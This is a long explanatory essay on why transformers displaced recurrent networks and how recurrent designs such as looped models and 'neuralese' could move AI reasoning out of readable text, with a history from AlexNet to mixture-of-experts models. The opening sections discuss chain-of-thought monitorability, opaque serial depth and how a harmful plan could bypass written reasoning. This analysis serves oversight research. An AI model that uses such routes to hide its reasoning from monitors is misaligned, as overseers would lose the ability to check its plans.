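# What decides which neural architectures win, and what this means for readable AI reasoning

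## Written reasoning, hidden reasoning and two kinds of recurrence

A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it performs, in what order, and what feeds into what. Nearly all of the most capable AI systems use an architecture called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It displaced an older family, recurrent networks, largely because it trains much faster on modern chips. As a side effect of its design, a transformer has to write intermediate steps as text when it works through a long problem. This matters for safety because people can read those steps. Other architectures could do the same work in lists of numbers that nobody can read directly.

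### How a language model produces a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Each run is a forward pass, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand forward passes.

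In a forward pass, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and sends that list up through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, then a feed-forward block transforms the list at each position separately. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The top layer's hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

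### What training adjusts

Training changes a model's parameters, or weights, which determine how each layer transforms its input. Large models have billions of them; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. A user's prompt changes only the hidden states, not the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text. At every position, the training program compares the prediction with the token that follows. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.82 for a probability of 0.44 and close to zero for a probability near one. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the penalty, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

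Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and has no reference text. The model generates a complete attempt at a task, such as a proof or a program, a grader scores the result, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Each attempt typically receives a single score, whereas pretraining provides a signal at every token. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in text) before they answer. The grader usually scores only the outcome. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training therefore treats the chain of thought much like the model's internal activations, in that it doesn't specify what the model should write there and changes the text only according to how well it leads to a rewarded answer.

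### All positions at once in training, one token at a time in use

In pretraining the whole text already exists, so the program can supply the true preceding words at every position. The model can learn to predict what follows "So long and thanks for all" without first producing "all". Each position is therefore a separate prediction problem, and a transformer can work on all of them in parallel.

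This is possible because each hidden state in a transformer depends only on hidden states from lower layers, at the same position and earlier ones. A chip can therefore compute layer 1 for every position simultaneously, then layer 2 for every position, and so on. A 94-layer transformer processes a text of 10,000 tokens in 94 successive stages, and a text twice as long still takes 94. If each position had to wait for the previous one to pass through every layer, the 10,000-token text would take 940,000 stages, most of which would leave the chip nearly idle.

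Generation has no such shortcut, because each token depends on the one before it, which does not exist until the previous forward pass has finished. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the restriction on information flow therefore has no benefit during generation, because the model is already working one token at a time.

### Why long reasoning goes through text

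A small problem shows what the restriction costs. A list holds twelve numbers, beginning 4, 7, 1, 9. Start from 2. For each entry, square the current number, add the entry, and keep the last two digits. The results run 8, 71, 42, 73 and onwards, and none can be had without the one before. (A network could memorise shortcuts for two-digit numbers, so the example stands in for problems that have none.)

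Suppose a toy transformer has four layers, each able to carry out one step, and each number is one token. If the model must answer immediately, it gets only as far as 73. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so it has to happen one layer higher, and after four steps there are no layers left. Having read a long text beforehand does not help. The model keeps its earlier hidden states in memory, but each layer can read only those from below it, so lower layers can never use a result from the top layer's hidden states for further steps.

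Only the written token returns to the first layer. If the model writes 73, the next forward pass can use that number to take four more steps. The model finishes the list in three passes, and the text then contains two of the intermediate results. An overseer does not see every step, but the model never takes more hidden steps in a row than it has layers.

Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, made this argument for real transformers, saying that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave mathematical support for this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showing that writing intermediate steps lets transformers perform serial computation that they otherwise can't.

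Only the chosen token passes from the hidden state to the bottom layer of the next pass, which makes the channel very narrow. A token from a vocabulary of 151,936 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a modest hidden state of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 32,768 bits. This is the main reason researchers keep trying to widen the channel.

The argument covers only work that is truly serial, and many problems that look serial are not. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A network can work out the answer for neighbouring pairs of digits in one layer, combine those results in pairs in the next, and so handle 1,024 digits in ten layers. The architecture also doesn't force the written tokens to mean what they appear to mean. They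 usually do because the model was pretrained on human text, and a harmful plan simple enough to fit inside the forward passes need not appear in the text at all. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud, which holds for hard serial tasks, from the *propensity* to do so, which is a habit that later training could remove.

### Counting serial operations

Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can perform 470 main operations in sequence between one token and the next. It is a useful example because, with 94 layers, it was unusually deep for an open model of 2025. Each layer has five main operations that must follow one another, three in attention and two in the feed-forward block (94 × 5 = 470). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the model's size as 235 billion parameters, but most of that is width, meaning calculations that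 run side by side and do not lengthen the sequence. In a thousand tokens of reasoning, the model can perform 470,000 operations in sequence, with a readable token after every 470.

The figure depends on what one calls an operation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a stricter measure. They break the network into elementary steps that combine at most two numbers. Adding 4,096 numbers then counts as twelve steps, because one can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. They also mark the points in the computation that a person could interpret, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps between such points that doesn't pass through another, in the shallowest reasonable circuit that computes the same thing. Nobody knows how to find that circuit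 in general, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. Among the Google Gemma 3 models they examined, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17)

Here *D* is the number of values in a hidden state and *T* is the length of the text in tokens. With 94 layers, *D* = 4,096 and *T* = 32,768, the formula gives 94 × 80 = 7,520. Counts of 470 and several thousand can therefore describe the same kind of machine, so comparisons make sense only between counts made the same way. Longer texts barely raise the count, because doubling *T* adds one step per layer.

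Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and it found that depth has increased little in recent years. Developers have instead lengthened reasoning by letting models write more.

In measuring opaque serial depth, Redwood Research counts a token as readable if the model first learned it from human-made material and training does not pass error signals back through it. The token still counts if later reinforcement learning turns the reasoning into gibberish. Opaque serial depth describes what an architecture allows and can be worked out before training starts, but it does not measure how clearly a given model writes.

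### Three ways to add recurrence

Recurrence means feeding a network's own results back into it. The word covers designs with very different consequences, and the twelve-number list separates them.

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its hidden states through the same layers several times before it produces each token. If the toy transformer loops its four layers three times, it has twelve steps available and can finish the list without writing anything down. With a list of 24 numbers, it would again have to write down one intermediate result. Looping a whole stack *k* times multiplies opaque serial depth by *k*, so the effect on oversight depends on how large *k* is. A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary one with 120, but has fewer weights. Training stays parallel because all positions go through each loop together, so the toy model needs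 twelve stages for a text of any length. The corresponding weakness, which Mozer and colleagues stress, is that each dependent step still moves the result to a later layer, so a long enough chain of steps runs out of layers however many loops the designer chooses.

Token-to-token recurrence removes that limit. The model feeds the top layer's hidden state at one position into the bottom layer at the next. The toy model can now carry 8, then 71, then 42 in its hidden state as it reads the list, whether the list has twelve entries or twelve thousand. In COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta, hidden states replace the written chain of thought. Redwood Research estimates that a thousand such steps would give a thousand times the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass. Researchers call long chains of these hidden steps neuralese.

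A model with this kind of recurrence can still write ordinary text. The design in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* combines the previous hidden state with the token just sampled and feeds both back in. Wang and colleagues say that this increases only the bandwidth of the feedback, not the total serial depth of generation. That is correct, since an ordinary transformer can already reason at length through its tokens. But the *opaque* depth does increase, because there is now a path through the whole computation that bypasses the text. A chain of thought from such a model therefore no longer shows that the reasoning had to go through the text.

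This kind of recurrence is hard to train. Position 1,000 cannot start until position 999 has gone through the full stack, which gives the 940,000 stages described above. Error signals also have to travel back through all of those steps (backpropagation through time), and they tend to fade along the way (the vanishing gradient problem). Wang and colleagues avoid the wait by running several parallel passes over the text, each using the hidden states from the pass before. Running *k* passes trains the model to carry information across *k* − 1 tokens, and each pass takes about as much compute as an ordinary one.

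The remaining design is simple linear recurrence, which is already common. The hidden state moves from one position to the next within the same layer, and each update can only multiply the old state by certain factors and add something new. If the task were only to add up the list, starting from 2, the running totals would be 6, 13, 14 and 23, but they wouldn't have to be computed in that order. One part of a chip could add 4 and 7 while another added 1 and 9, and a list of twelve entries would take four rounds instead of twelve. Squaring rules this out, because a number must be known before it can be squared. Layers with linear updates can therefore train in parallel even though they look sequential. In Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, 30 of the 40 layers are of a linear type called Gated DeltaNet and the other ten use standard attention, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via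 SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026).

Estimates of how much opaque depth such layers add depend on whether they use this regrouping. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a general bound for recurrent layers that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Redwood Research estimates a much smaller increase for Mamba and DeltaNet, two widely used linear designs, because both have an equivalent parallel calculation. The lower estimate is the better guide, since opaque depth is defined by the shallowest circuit. It also fits with a report by Mozer and colleagues that models with purely linear updates are in general no more expressive than an ordinary transformer, though some variants of DeltaNet are more expressive and can still be trained in parallel.

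| Design | Path of the hidden state | Training parallel across positions? | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up the stack once per token | Yes | One forward pass |
| Looped model | Up the same layers *k* times per token | Yes | Up to *k* forward passes |
| Simple linear recurrence | Sideways within a layer | Yes, by regrouping the updates | Moderately more than one forward pass |
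| Token-to-token recurrence | From the top at one position to the bottom at the next | No | One forward pass times the number of hidden steps |

Other authors make the same distinction in different words. Mozer and colleagues separate recurrence in depth from recurrence in step. *Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey of the field by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), sorts methods into "vertical" and "horizontal".

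The two kinds of recurrence can be hard to separate in practice, because some looped models save memory by letting different loops share the same storage for past hidden states. The post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a model with ten loops and five storage slots, in which the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. At the next token, the first loop then reads the sixth loop's result from the previous token. This passes information from late in one token's computation to early in the next without going through text, and it can happen at every token. A small number of loops therefore limits the hidden work per token, but it limits the hidden work over a whole answer only if the storage scheme prevents this transfer.

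### The question for architecture

Transformers lack the connection that would let them reason at length in hidden states. Designers left it out so that a transformer could train on a whole text at once, and readable reasoning was a side effect. This may not last. Reinforcement learning takes up a growing part of training, and in that phase the model generates its attempts one token at a time whatever its architecture, which weakens the reason for leaving the connection out. The question became a practical one in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with looped layers (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

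The factors that led to the transformer's success include parallel training, a good fit with available chips, stability at scale and mature software. These may still favour designs that reason in text over one kind of recurrence but not the other. Looped models can be trained in parallel, so the need for parallel training doesn't prevent their adoption. How much looping weakens oversight depends on the number of loops and on how the model stores its past states. Token-to-token recurrence would weaken oversight far more, but the need for parallel training has so far prevented its adoption.

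## The historical record to 2020: from recurrent networks to transformers

AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, used a basic design that had changed little since the late 1980s. The chips, datasets and software available had changed much more. Between 1997 and 2020, language models shifted from recurrent networks to transformers, partly because transformers trained faster and partly because they learned more from the same amount of computation.

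### Graphics chips and AlexNet

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every location. The sum at one location doesn't depend on the sum at any other, so a chip can compute them all at once. Yann LeCun showed in Toronto in the late 1980s that networks with these layers could learn to read handwritten digits (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Computer History Museum). Even so, neural networks could not consistently beat other machine-learning methods for the next two decades. Hsu says they lacked large datasets and affordable computing power.

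Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). Graphics chips, or GPUs, were built to do many such multiplications in parallel for 3D games. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that let programmers use its GPUs for other kinds of calculation. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford completed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs several orders of magnitude larger than any before it.

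*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million images for five to six days, using two gaming graphics cards. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, where each system could make five guesses per image, AlexNet's guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

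The cards also shaped the architecture. Each had 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of it on each card and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. The third layer took input from both cards, while each half of the fourth took input only from the card it was on. This wiring kept communication between the cards acceptably low relative to computation.

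Ease of training mattered too. Earlier networks usually applied the tanh function to each sum. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so it passes back very small error signals. AlexNet used max(0, *x*), which doesn't flatten out for positive inputs. In a test on a smaller network, this change cut the training iterations needed to reach a given error rate by a factor of six. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. They also published their GPU code, so other groups did not have to write their own.

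Suitable hardware alone was not enough. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network that a Swiss group trained on GPUs, won four image-recognition contests. According to Hsu, it failed to change the field because the datasets were small. AlexNet combined parallel computation, suitable chips, a trainable design and good code with enough data to show what they could do together. Its creators expected to get better results just by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

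### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Text poses a different problem from images because a word may depend on one that came hundreds of words earlier. A recurrent network seems a natural choice because it carries forward a hidden state that can in principle hold anything it has read.

Recurrent networks are hard to train because error signals have to travel back through all the steps. At each step, the training program multiplies the signal by a factor that describes how strongly one hidden state affects the next. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) compares this process to multiplying many ordinary numbers together.

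If the factor is 0.9 at every step, the error signal is multiplied by about 0.000027 over 100 steps, so the first step receives almost no correction. This is called the vanishing gradient problem (the gradient is the full set of error signals for the weights). If the factor is 1.1, the signal is multiplied by about 13,800, and a single update can change the weights far too much. This is called the exploding gradient problem. The error signal stays usable over 100 steps only if the factor stays very close to 1.

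In a real network the hidden state is a list of numbers, so each factor is a matrix:

∂*x*ₜ/∂*x*ₖ = the product, for *i* from *k* + 1 to *t*, of *W*ᵀ · diag(σ′(*x*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *x*ₜ is the hidden state at step *t*, *W* holds the recurrent weights, and σ′ is the slope of the function that the network applies to each number in the hidden state. The signal must vanish if the largest factor by which *W* can stretch a list of numbers, times the function's steepest slope, is below 1. The steepest slope is 1 for tanh and a quarter for the sigmoid, another common choice, so with the sigmoid the weights must stretch a signal more than fourfold before it can explode.

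Pascanu and colleagues proposed a simple remedy for exploding gradients. Whenever the gradient's overall size exceeds a threshold, the training program shrinks it to the threshold and keeps its direction. Vanishing gradients are harder to treat, because a signal near zero may mean either that the early word is irrelevant or that the network has not yet learned that it matters. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) point out that the training program cannot distinguish the two cases.

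Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, had already shown that the problem has a more fundamental cause than a poor choice of weights. They devised a very simple test of memory. The first few values of a sequence determine which of two classes it belongs to, and the rest are noise, so the network has to remember a single bit until the end. They trained a single recurrent neuron, which could settle into either of two stable states, on the core of this task. With sequences of 20 steps, training usually failed if the noise was strong or the initial recurrent weight was small. As the sequences grew longer, it became extremely difficult to train the neuron at all.

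Bengio and colleagues explained that reliable storage conflicts with learning. To hold a bit safely amid noise, a network must damp disturbances, so that a small change in its state shrinks with every step. The error signal measures how much a small early change would alter the final state, so a network that damps noise also damps the error signal. The researchers proved that a network that stores information in stable states of this kind can either resist noise or learn efficiently by gradient descent, but not both, and better chips would not have changed that.

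### What the LSTM repaired and what it left serial

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, found a way around the conflict. Their network, the LSTM, has memory cells that normally carry their contents forward unchanged. In the form that later became standard, each cell follows a simple rule:

new cell value = forget gate × old cell value + input gate × new content

The network computes each gate as a number between 0 and 1 at every step. An input gate near 0 keeps noise out of the cell, so the noise doesn't have to be damped later. The forget gate can then stay near 1 and let error signals through. With the forget gate at 0.99, about 37% of the signal survives 100 steps. The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate and kept the old value in full. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) also attributes the LSTM's long memory to a connection from each cell to itself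 with a weight near 1.

The new network could learn to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart, and it solved artificial long-delay tasks that no earlier recurrent network had solved. It needed a constant amount of computation per weight at each step, so even with the longer memory, total computation grew only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

Training remained serial, however, because the gates at each step depend on the network's output at the previous step. The rule for the cell is linear, so if the gates were known in advance, the calculation could be regrouped to train in parallel, as simple linear recurrences can. Designers of later state-space models removed the gates' dependence on the previous output.

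A GPU can still do useful work on an LSTM by processing step 50 of many texts at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) points out that memory limits this approach for long texts. Fewer of them fit on the chip together, even though they have the most steps to get through. But the paper also describes LSTMs and other recurrent networks as firmly established at the top of language modelling and translation, a position they had reached on GPUs despite training serially. Researchers accepted the slow training because the LSTM's stability made it the best sequence model they had.

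### The 2017 transformer

Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept attention, which earlier translation systems had added to a recurrent network. They compared layer types on three measures. In the table, *n* is the length of the text, *d* the number of values in a hidden state and *k* the width of a convolutional filter. The entries show only how each measure grows.

| Type of layer | Arithmetic | Operations that must happen in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
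|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | *n*² · *d* | Constant | Constant |
| Recurrent | *n* · *d*² | *n* | *n* |
| Convolutional | *k* · *n* · *d*² | Constant | log*ₖ* *n* |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and hidden states of 512 values, these terms come to about 1.3 million for attention and 13 million for recurrence. Attention therefore needed less arithmetic at the lengths common in translation. For a text of 10,000 tokens, recurrence needs less, about 2.6 billion against 51 billion for attention. But the recurrent layer would still need 10,000 steps in a row, so attention could finish sooner on a chip with enough parallel capacity.

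Vaswani and colleagues tested the design by training it to translate from English into German and French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with human reference translations. The table gives their figures, with training compute in floating-point operations. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Cost, German | Cost, French |
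|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL (recurrent) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On German, the base model beat every earlier system, including the ensembles, after twelve hours of training on eight GPUs. It used about a seventh of the training compute of the recurrent GNMT and a third of that of ConvS2S. The French results were more mixed. The base model scored below all the rivals listed, and the paper gives two scores for the big model, 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. Either score beats all the earlier single models, and the big model used less than a quarter of their training compute. The lower score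 would fall short of the best ensembles.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated training compute by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an estimate of each GPU's speed. This method measures the chip capacity a training run occupied, including capacity that sat idle. A serial model's figure therefore includes both the arithmetic it does and the capacity it leaves unused. These figures alone cannot show how much of the transformer's advantage came from parallel training.

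### What else the transformer had

Two convolutional rivals to the transformer, ByteNet and ConvS2S, also processed all positions in parallel, so they help show how much parallelism contributed to its success. On English-to-German translation, ByteNet scored 23.75 BLEU, below the recurrent GNMT, while ConvS2S scored slightly above GNMT with less than half the training compute. Parallel training reduced the compute needed to train a sequence model, but it did not produce the transformer's lead in quality.

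One difference between the architectures was the number of layers needed to connect distant positions. A convolutional filter of width 3 covers only neighbouring positions, so connecting two words 1,000 tokens apart takes hundreds of layers. ByteNet's filters skip over positions, with gaps that widen from layer to layer, which reduces the number to about seven. Attention connects any two positions in one layer. Short paths help training because every additional layer multiplies the error signal by another factor, which is also why long paths hurt recurrent networks.

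Attention accesses positions directly, but it averages over them and so blurs them together. Vaswani and colleagues countered this by running eight smaller attention calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. A version with a single head scored 0.9 BLEU lower than the best setting.

The transformer also suited existing chips and code particularly well. Attention scores how relevant each position is to every other. One established method ran a small neural network on each pair of positions, while another multiplied two lists of numbers and added up the products. In theory, the two methods needed similar amounts of computation. Vaswani and colleagues chose the second because it could use highly optimised matrix-multiplication code, so it ran much faster and used less memory. Their experiments suggested that a more sophisticated scoring method might have worked better.

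Several other choices kept training stable. Each attention score adds up 64 products, which gives the scores a spread of about 8 when the products are of typical size. Scores that large would put nearly all the attention on one position and leave almost no error signal for the rest, so the model divides them by √64, or 8. Each block adds its input to its output, which gives error signals a direct route down through the layers, much as the LSTM's memory cell does back through time. The model also rescales its hidden states after each block, and training begins with small updates that grow over the first 4,000 steps.

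Two of the eight contributors to "Attention Is All You Need", Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, spent much of their time on a new software library, tensor2tensor. The paper credits it with greatly improving the results and "massively accelerating our research". The team released the code, so other groups could start from a working transformer.

The 2017 results don't show how much each of these factors contributed, because the paper compares complete systems. Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads, the depth and the width of their model, but they did not replace attention with convolution while keeping everything else the same. Some of the stability measures would have worked just as well in a convolutional network.

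### Whether the advantage depends on scale

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made a more controlled comparison at OpenAI. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens.

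Because this comparison was by size, training speed cannot explain the gap. Where the gap appears suggests that it comes from how the two architectures store earlier text. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a hidden state of fixed size, so it has to leave out more as the passage gets longer. A transformer keeps the hidden states for every earlier position and can use any of them.

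Kaplan and colleagues also found that transformers improve predictably. The model's loss, its average prediction penalty, fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data or compute, and some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times as much compute, well allocated, cut the loss by about 11%. The exact shape of the network hardly mattered, and even changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. A laboratory could therefore estimate a larger transformer's loss before paying to train it, and it did not need to search for a new design at each size.

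Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss as a transformer. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and they put this part at 1.9. The remainder fell with compute *C*, in floating-point operations, as follows:

transformer: 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

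The small difference between the exponents has a large effect. To halve its avoidable loss, a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute, while an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute that leading models used in 2017 implies that an LSTM would need about 77 times the transformer's compute. Of the earlier estimates by other researchers, one was 60 times and another was 20 to 50 times.

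These figures count operations, not hours, so they leave out the benefit of parallel training. A laboratory that switched to transformers needed fewer operations and could also run them faster. Most later refinements made far less difference. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt a 2017-style transformer and measured an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093.

The factor of 77 is a rough estimate. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the passages were only 128 tokens long. Since LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, short passages may understate the gap. But the LSTM may have been at a disadvantage, because it had a single layer and its error signals travelled back only 32 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers performed worse, but they acknowledge that there is little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the best ways to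 scale transformers took years to work out.

The extrapolation is also sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they studied, including the move to transformers, made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, that total could range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured results at small scale. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

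An advantage that grows with scale is easy to miss in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some designs might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A laboratory may therefore have to spend heavily before it can tell whether any successor to the transformer is an improvement.

### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which lost for a long time. The main algorithms existed by 1989, but the processors of the time were poor at the parallel arithmetic neural networks needed. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same with two processor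 cores and four GPUs. Software was also an obstacle, since AI researchers mostly worked in Lisp and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

Hooker worries that the same thing is now happening to other ideas. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Computer Architecture Today, describe a feedback loop in which algorithms that suit existing chips come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. They also give the opposing view that deep learning won fairly because it makes the best use of growing computing power.

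Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience and large-scale machine learning, argues that successful methods adapt the same general principles to different machines, so hardware does not determine the winners arbitrarily. He says he states this case more strongly than he believes it. On his account, brains and artificial networks both learn largely by prediction, using large, flexible networks. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts and learns from one experience at a time, so it reuses a limited number of neurons through recurrence. GPUs have far more power available and are best at large blocks of identical arithmetic, so networks that run on them use many layers and process a whole sequence at once. He adds that physical constraints largely determine how GPUs are designed, so their design is not arbitrary either.

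Both accounts predict that serial recurrence will lose on GPUs, so the transformer's success alone doesn't show which is right. Under Hooker's account, a better method may be going unnoticed for lack of suitable hardware. Millidge's argument implies instead that recurrence on other hardware would reach similar abilities.

One way to test this is to take speed out of the comparison. If transformers had won only because GPUs run them quickly, they should lose their lead when researchers compare models by size or number of operations. They kept it in experiments by Kaplan and colleagues and by Gundlach and colleagues. This is good evidence that speed alone doesn't explain why transformers won, at least against the LSTM. It isn't conclusive, because researchers put more effort into tuning popular architectures, and an architecture may have become popular because it suited the hardware.

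*FlashRNN* (2024) provides another test of whether recurrent networks lost to transformers because of poor software. It presents code that adapts traditional recurrent networks to modern GPUs, but the code cannot remove the dependence of each step on the one before. It includes an option to cut off the error signals that pass through the recurrent weights, which speeds up training but typically makes the network learn less well. At least part of the slowness therefore comes from recurrence itself.

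Researchers can also compare many designs under identical conditions. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) set out to do this for variants of the transformer, using the same software and hardware for all of them. This prevents differences in equipment from distorting the results, but it can't detect a hardware lottery, because the shared type of chip may favour some designs.

A decisive test would require building chips for serial recurrence, tuning recurrent networks on them as thoroughly as others have tuned transformers on GPUs, and comparing the best results for the same money. A clear win for the recurrent networks would support Hooker, while roughly equal results would support Millidge. The test would be slow and expensive, since by Hooker's figures a new generation of chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop.

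## The historical record since 2020: which alternatives to the transformer were adopted

In late 2026, most large open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) are still broadly transformers, but developers have replaced many of the parts. A mixture of experts usually replaces the ordinary feed-forward block, and in some of the largest models recurrent layers have replaced about three-quarters of the attention layers. We can test the idea that designs win when they train in parallel, suit the chips, stay stable at scale and have good software against these changes. Every replacement that spread widely trains in parallel. The other three conditions have been less strict, because companies wrote new software and worked around poorly suited hardware when they expected a large enough gain.

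### Most proposed changes did not transfer

Researchers proposed dozens of changes to the transformer in its first three years, but developers adopted very few. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried to find out why. They rebuilt more than 40 of the changes in one Google codebase, trained each version with the same data and settings, and compared the results with a baseline model of 223 million parameters.

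Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were usually minor (a better activation function, for instance), added parameters or computation, or were developed in the codebase the team used for its tests. The team asked the creators of 12 methods to check its versions for mistakes. Six replied, and all confirmed that the versions were correct. Narang and colleagues suspected that many improvements depend on details of the code and tasks their inventors used to test them.

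One failure was the Universal Transformer, an early looped model. It used about four times as much computation as the ordinary transformer and ended with a higher loss, 2.05 against 1.84, though it also had far fewer weights. The team then tried 25 other configurations. Only two improved on the first attempt, by cutting the loops from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly larger, and neither matched the ordinary transformer.

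Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two changes improved benchmark scores significantly. One of them made training collapse at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds.

The rise in loss was a poor predictor of the drop in benchmark accuracy. Attention normally uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into shares that add up to one. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points.

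Designs that do poorly in small tests can also work in large models. Attention residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, lowered the score by 6 points in the Tencent test. The Chinese company Moonshot nevertheless uses a version of them in Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot found small but consistent gains for about 4% more training cost. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method, which may explain part of the difference.

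### Mixture of experts

An ordinary feed-forward block uses all its weights on every token. A mixture of experts replaces it with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. The model can then hold far more weights without doing much more arithmetic. MiniMax-M2, a Chinese model from October 2025, has 229.9 billion weights but uses 9.8 billion for each token, because each layer runs 8 of its 256 experts.

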